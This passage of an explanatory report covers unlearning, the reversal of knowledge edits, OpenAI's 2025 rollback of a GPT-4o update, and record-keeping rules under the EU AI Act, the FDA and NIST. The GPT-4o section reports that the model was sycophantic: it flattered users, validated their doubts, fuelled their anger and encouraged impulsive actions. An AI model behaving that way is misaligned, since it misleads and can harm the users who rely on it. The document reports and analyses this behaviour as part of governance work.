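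Other results are more encouraging. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation, although the 4-bit models became somewhat less capable in general. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results after 4-bit quantisation. Its models still reproduced little of the forgotten news text word for word, but their score for knowledge of the text's content rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. On a set of books, that score fell.

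Removed information therefore often returns after compression, but not always. The two more favourable results come from papers that introduced the methods they tested, and all these tests concern remembered information, not a habit such as sending refunds. A company should repeat its removal tests on the exact compressed model it will serve, because testing only the full-precision version could miss a capability that compression restores.

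### Reversing edits without the original weights

A company may receive a model that someone else has edited, without a copy of the original. ROME, a widely studied editing method, changes a fact by adding a rank-1 matrix to one of the model's weight matrices, as a rank-1 adapter does. The new fact tends to be unusually prominent in the edited matrix, which makes it possible to find and remove.

Youssef and colleagues split the edited matrix into a sum of simpler ones, ordered by size, and drop the largest few. This restored the original model's next word for 94% of edits on the older model GPT2-XL, 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen2.5. Each figure is the best of up to 15 settings, and someone without the original model could not choose the best setting this way. The method also removed edits more reliably than it recovered the old answers. At the best Llama 3 setting, the model still gave the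 planted answer in about 6% of cases, and in roughly 14% it gave neither the planted answer nor the original one.

A related method by Youssef and colleagues infers the planted answer from the weights alone. It was right in at least 88% of cases for edits made with ROME or a close variant, but in less than 3% for AlphaEdit, whose edits stand out less.

Dropping the largest parts of a matrix removes good edits along with bad ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead shrink selected numbers within those parts, in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*. They made 100 edits and then tried to reverse 50. On Llama 3 with ROME, the model's next word matched the original model's for 76% of the facts they tried to reverse and stayed unchanged for 84% of the others. With MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers, the figures fell to 59% and 55%. The method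 also needs a list of the edits to reverse.

These methods are useful when the original is gone, but restoring a saved checkpoint is exact and works for any kind of change.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

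OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a process it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later. During that time, a record with a single entry for "ChatGPT" could not have shown which model a particular user had.

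OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its later account described several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspected that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and restoring the whole previous version did not test it. The rollback could work before anyone had established the cause because OpenAI still had that version.

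The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It later said it would add such tests, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measured results look good.

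## Which laws and standards require such records?

Some organisations are required by law or contract to record changes to their systems. The main rules cover AI systems, medical devices or software in general. None of the provisions described here mentions agent skills, so whether they apply to a skill is a matter of interpretation.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is binding law, but most of its record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered. Drafting refunds is probably not listed there, so these duties would probably not apply to refund-helper.

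Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that supplies the system or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

Two recent EU texts mention AI agents, but neither requires a separate record of an agent's skills. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

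### When a change requires a new assessment

Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under *Article 43*, paragraph 4, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if only the current deployer will use it.

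*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this definition to a retailer that buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, gives it their attendance records and adds video analysis. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the department only adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model.

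CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including new external tools, additional data sources, agent scaffolding (software that directs the model's work) and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. A skill could introduce any of these. The proposed list also includes unlearning, so removing something from a model may require a new assessment too. Returning to the exact version that the provider assessed should be easier to defend, although Article 43 has no separate rule for rollbacks.

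These suggestions are not law, and the Commission was still drafting its guidelines in June 2026. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported CERRE's series, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these requirements if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

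Suppliers of tools and components for a high-risk system also need a written agreement with the system's provider about the information they will share. But the Omnibus exempts those who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. A company that downloads a skill from a public registry may therefore have no right to the skill's test results, and would have to produce its own.

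Assessing each system separately can also miss how a change to one affects the others. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and one supplies patients' risk scores to two others. Its vendor recalibrates the scores under a plan declared in advance. The update improves that system's accuracy for elderly patients, but those two systems now receive scores unlike the ones used to validate them. Perhaps no single system has undergone a substantial modification, although the combined risk has changed. Refund-report had the same problem when refund-helper changed from cents to dollars. A record therefore needs a dependencies field even where no rule requires one.

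The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software products more generally, defines substantial modification similarly. CERRE describes draft Commission guidance under which the test is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. If that law applied to refund-helper, version 1.5 would probably meet this test, because an attacker who tricked it could make it send money, whereas tricking version 1.4 could only produce a bad draft.

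### Changes determined in advance

The AI Act allows some later changes without a new assessment. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that builds skills from its own runs arguably fits this description. A new version from an outside publisher fits less well, but the definition of substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

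A provider that sets out a broad plan for changes in its initial assessment can make more updates later, but needs more evidence at the start. For an agent that ranks job applicants, the plan might allow new skills that summarise CVs in other languages, with set tests for each language. It would not cover a skill that rejected applicants without human review.

### Technical documentation and logs

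The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. Several entries match fields in a provenance record:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier versions
- third-party tools, and how the provider used or modified them
- changes determined in advance, and how the system will remain compliant after them
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
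- relevant changes the provider made during the system's lifetime.

The signature on a test report identifies who was responsible for the test, but not necessarily who decided to install the change. *Annex IV* also does not require digests, a list of every installed copy, a saved earlier version or steps for undoing a change. Article 20 of the Act requires a provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, so a provider with no way to undo changes might struggle to comply.

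Logging is a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These include events that help identify a risk or a possible substantial modification. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify exactly what data to log. *Article 12* sets detailed minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record, for example, the start and end of each use. It would be sensible to log the version and digest of each skill an agent loads, but *Article 12* does not state this.

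Providers must keep documents much longer than logs. Article 18, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system's release. The same period applies to records of their quality management and of any changes that an outside assessment body approved. Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Deployers have a similar six-month duty.

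If a rejected applicant complained after eight months, the provider would still have the test reports but could lawfully have deleted the log showing which skill ran. A company that expects late complaints should keep a small part of each log for longer, such as the run identifier and skill digests, and delete personal details earlier.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties on documentation, logging and retention, along with the rules on which systems are high-risk:

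- For systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, they apply from 2 December 2027.
- For systems covered by EU product laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so the article still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. In practice, it will have little effect until the classification rules and requirements apply.

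The Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose a private company starts using a hiring agent in October 2027 and adds a skill in February 2028 that lets the agent reject applicants. If this is a significant design change, the rules will apply to the agent. To show that a system is still exempt, a company needs a dated record of its design before the relevant date and of every change since.

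### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed method for approving changes in advance. It reviews many medical devices before they are sold, and manufacturers normally have to submit significant later changes for another review. For software that uses AI, a manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA announced its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

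A plan has three main parts. Suppose a device looks for broken bones in X-ray images:

- The description of modifications states what will change. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the software on images from two more makes of X-ray machine.
- The modification protocol states how the manufacturer will make and test each change. According to the National Law Review, it covers data management, retraining, performance tests and update procedures.
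- The impact assessment considers how the changes affect safety and effectiveness. Retraining could help with the new machines but cause the software to miss fractures in images from the old ones.

The manufacturer must follow both the description and the protocol, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. Detecting tumours would be outside this plan because the description does not include it. Retraining on images from the two new machines would also be outside it if the manufacturer skipped a test in the protocol.

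The guidance is not binding and covers only medical devices. A manufacturer doesn't have to submit a plan, but if it relies on one, it must stay within the terms the FDA authorised.

The invented class approval for refund-helper already describes the permitted updates and the tests they must pass. It has no impact assessment, so the company could add one:

> An update could lead to refund drafts that are too large or name the wrong customer. The payment server limits drafts to $100 per order, and a staff member checks each one, so a bad draft would probably just waste staff time. Several small updates could gradually make the drafts worse, so we compare each new version with version 1.4.

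The main difference from the FDA's system is that refund-helper's owner would approve their own plan, without the independent review that the FDA gives a manufacturer's plan before allowing its use.

### NIST's controls for changes and logs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. US federal agencies have to select controls from it for their information systems, and some contracts extend this duty to suppliers. Other companies can use the catalogue voluntarily. Five controls in its fifth revision are especially relevant:

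- Change control (CM-3): the organisation decides which kinds of change need control. It reviews each proposed change for effects on security and privacy, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record of the decision. An addition to this control requires testing before the change becomes final.
- Retention of previous configurations (CM-2(3)): the organisation keeps a set number of earlier versions so that it can roll back.
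- Component inventory (CM-8): the organisation lists the system's components in enough detail to track them, and updates the list regularly.
- Signed components (CM-14): the system refuses to install chosen components unless they have a valid signature from an approved source.
- Protection of audit information (AU-9): the organisation protects logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion.

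NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. All three include the inventory and log protection. Only the moderate and high baselines include change control and keeping earlier configurations. None of them includes signed components, so an organisation has to add that control itself.

Organisations fill in many of a control's details themselves, and those choices can decide whether it works. If an agency put programs under change control but not text files, an edit to SKILL.md could escape review. If it kept only one earlier version, then after updating refund-helper from 1.5 to 1.6 it could restore only the faulty 1.5.

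NIST has begun adapting these controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays, which are sets of controls tailored to a particular kind of system, with separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about securing AI agents, including how much people already use rollback to deal with an agent's unwanted actions. Neither document created new duties. The question about rollback suggests that NIST did not regard it as settled practice for agents.

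### Which fields refund-helper would need

The table shows which fields of the refund-helper record each set of rules would require if it applied:

| Rules | Evidence | Approval | Location | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Parent versions; source evidence, including dated and signed test reports | Approval scope, for changes planned in advance | Dependencies, but not every copy | No specific field |
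| FDA change plan | Source evidence from the tests in the protocol | Approval scope, as a description of permitted changes | Not one of the plan's main parts | Not one of the plan's main parts |
| NIST SP 800-53, the five controls above | Source evidence from tests before the change; a valid signature | The decision, with its security and privacy review | Installation locations, in the inventory | Saved prior state |

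The company has no tests for version 1.5, so it would fail all three evidence requirements. It also has no decision to show under NIST's change control. The saved folder of version 1.4 would satisfy the control on earlier configurations, and the recorded locations would be a good start on an inventory.

The largest gap in these provisions is reversal. None of them specifically requires the company to list the 12 memory entries, the derived skill or the 40 refunds as consequences of version 1.5, so a company could meet the requirements in the table and still be unable to clean up after the update. NIST's controls cover the most fields, which makes them a sensible base even for a company with no duty to follow them. The company would then need to add fields for descendants, outside effects and tested reversal steps.
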